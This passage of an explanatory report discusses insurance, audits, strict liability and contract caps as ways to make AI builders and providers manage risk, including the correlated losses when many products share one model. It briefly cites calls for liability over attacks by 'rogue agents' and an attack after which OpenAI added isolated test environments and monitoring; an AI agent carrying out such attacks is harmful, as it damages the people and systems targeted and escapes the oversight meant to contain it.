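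An insurer might be a better customer for an audit than the builder. It loses money if a lenient auditor misses a fault, so it has a reason to choose a strict one, and it can refuse cover to a builder that withholds the full report. This would remove some of the conflict of interest that made Gujarat's old pollution audits unreliable. However, insurers compete for customers, and one that demands expensive audits may lose business to one that asks for a short questionnaire. An insurer also has no financial reason to look for harm that its policy excludes or that nobody will claim for.

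Insurers also risk many claims at once when their customers build on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 50 builders for $1 million each, and each has a 10 percent chance of a full claim in a given year. If the failures are independent, the insurer pays about $5 million in a typical year. If all 50 products use the same model and fail together, it pays nothing in most years and $50 million in about one year in ten. The average annual payout is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve. It would have to charge more, limit how many customers of one provider it covers, or exclude faults in the model. It would also have a strong interest in an audit of the provider, which none of the 50 builders could easily arrange alone.

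Blycha and colleagues argue that strict liability could discourage companies from using AI agents if they have no practical way to manage and insure the risk. The concern is reasonable for small builders, which might leave the market or operate without enough money to pay claims. It is a weaker argument for relieving firms of liability, because victims would then bear the losses. The European Commission must report by December 2030 on how the new Directive is working, including whether firms can get product liability insurance.

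### Does liability change safety spending?

Senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI. They argue that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Shavell's theory supports the general idea, but no study seems to have measured whether liability, a contract cap or an insurance policy has changed what an AI company spends on safety.

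OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack shows why the effect of liability on safety is difficult to measure. The company introduced more isolated test environments and extra monitoring before California sued, so the suit can't have caused those changes. OpenAI may have acted out of fear of being sued, embarrassment, pressure from customers or a wish to prevent another attack.

Comparing European products launched just before and just after 8 December 2026 would help only a little, because the old directive already imposed strict liability for defective products. Many builders will also update their software often enough to bring it under the new directive, and a provider is unlikely to make separate models for before and after the date.

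Contracts might be more informative. Some builders negotiate a higher cap than others, and researchers with access to the contracts could check whether providers fix faults faster for those customers. They would have to account for customer size, because builders that negotiate higher caps are probably larger customers, whose complaints a provider would take seriously anyway. Insurers could run a cleaner test by offering a random half of their customers a premium discount for audits, then comparing how many in each half bought an audit, what they repaired and how many claims followed.
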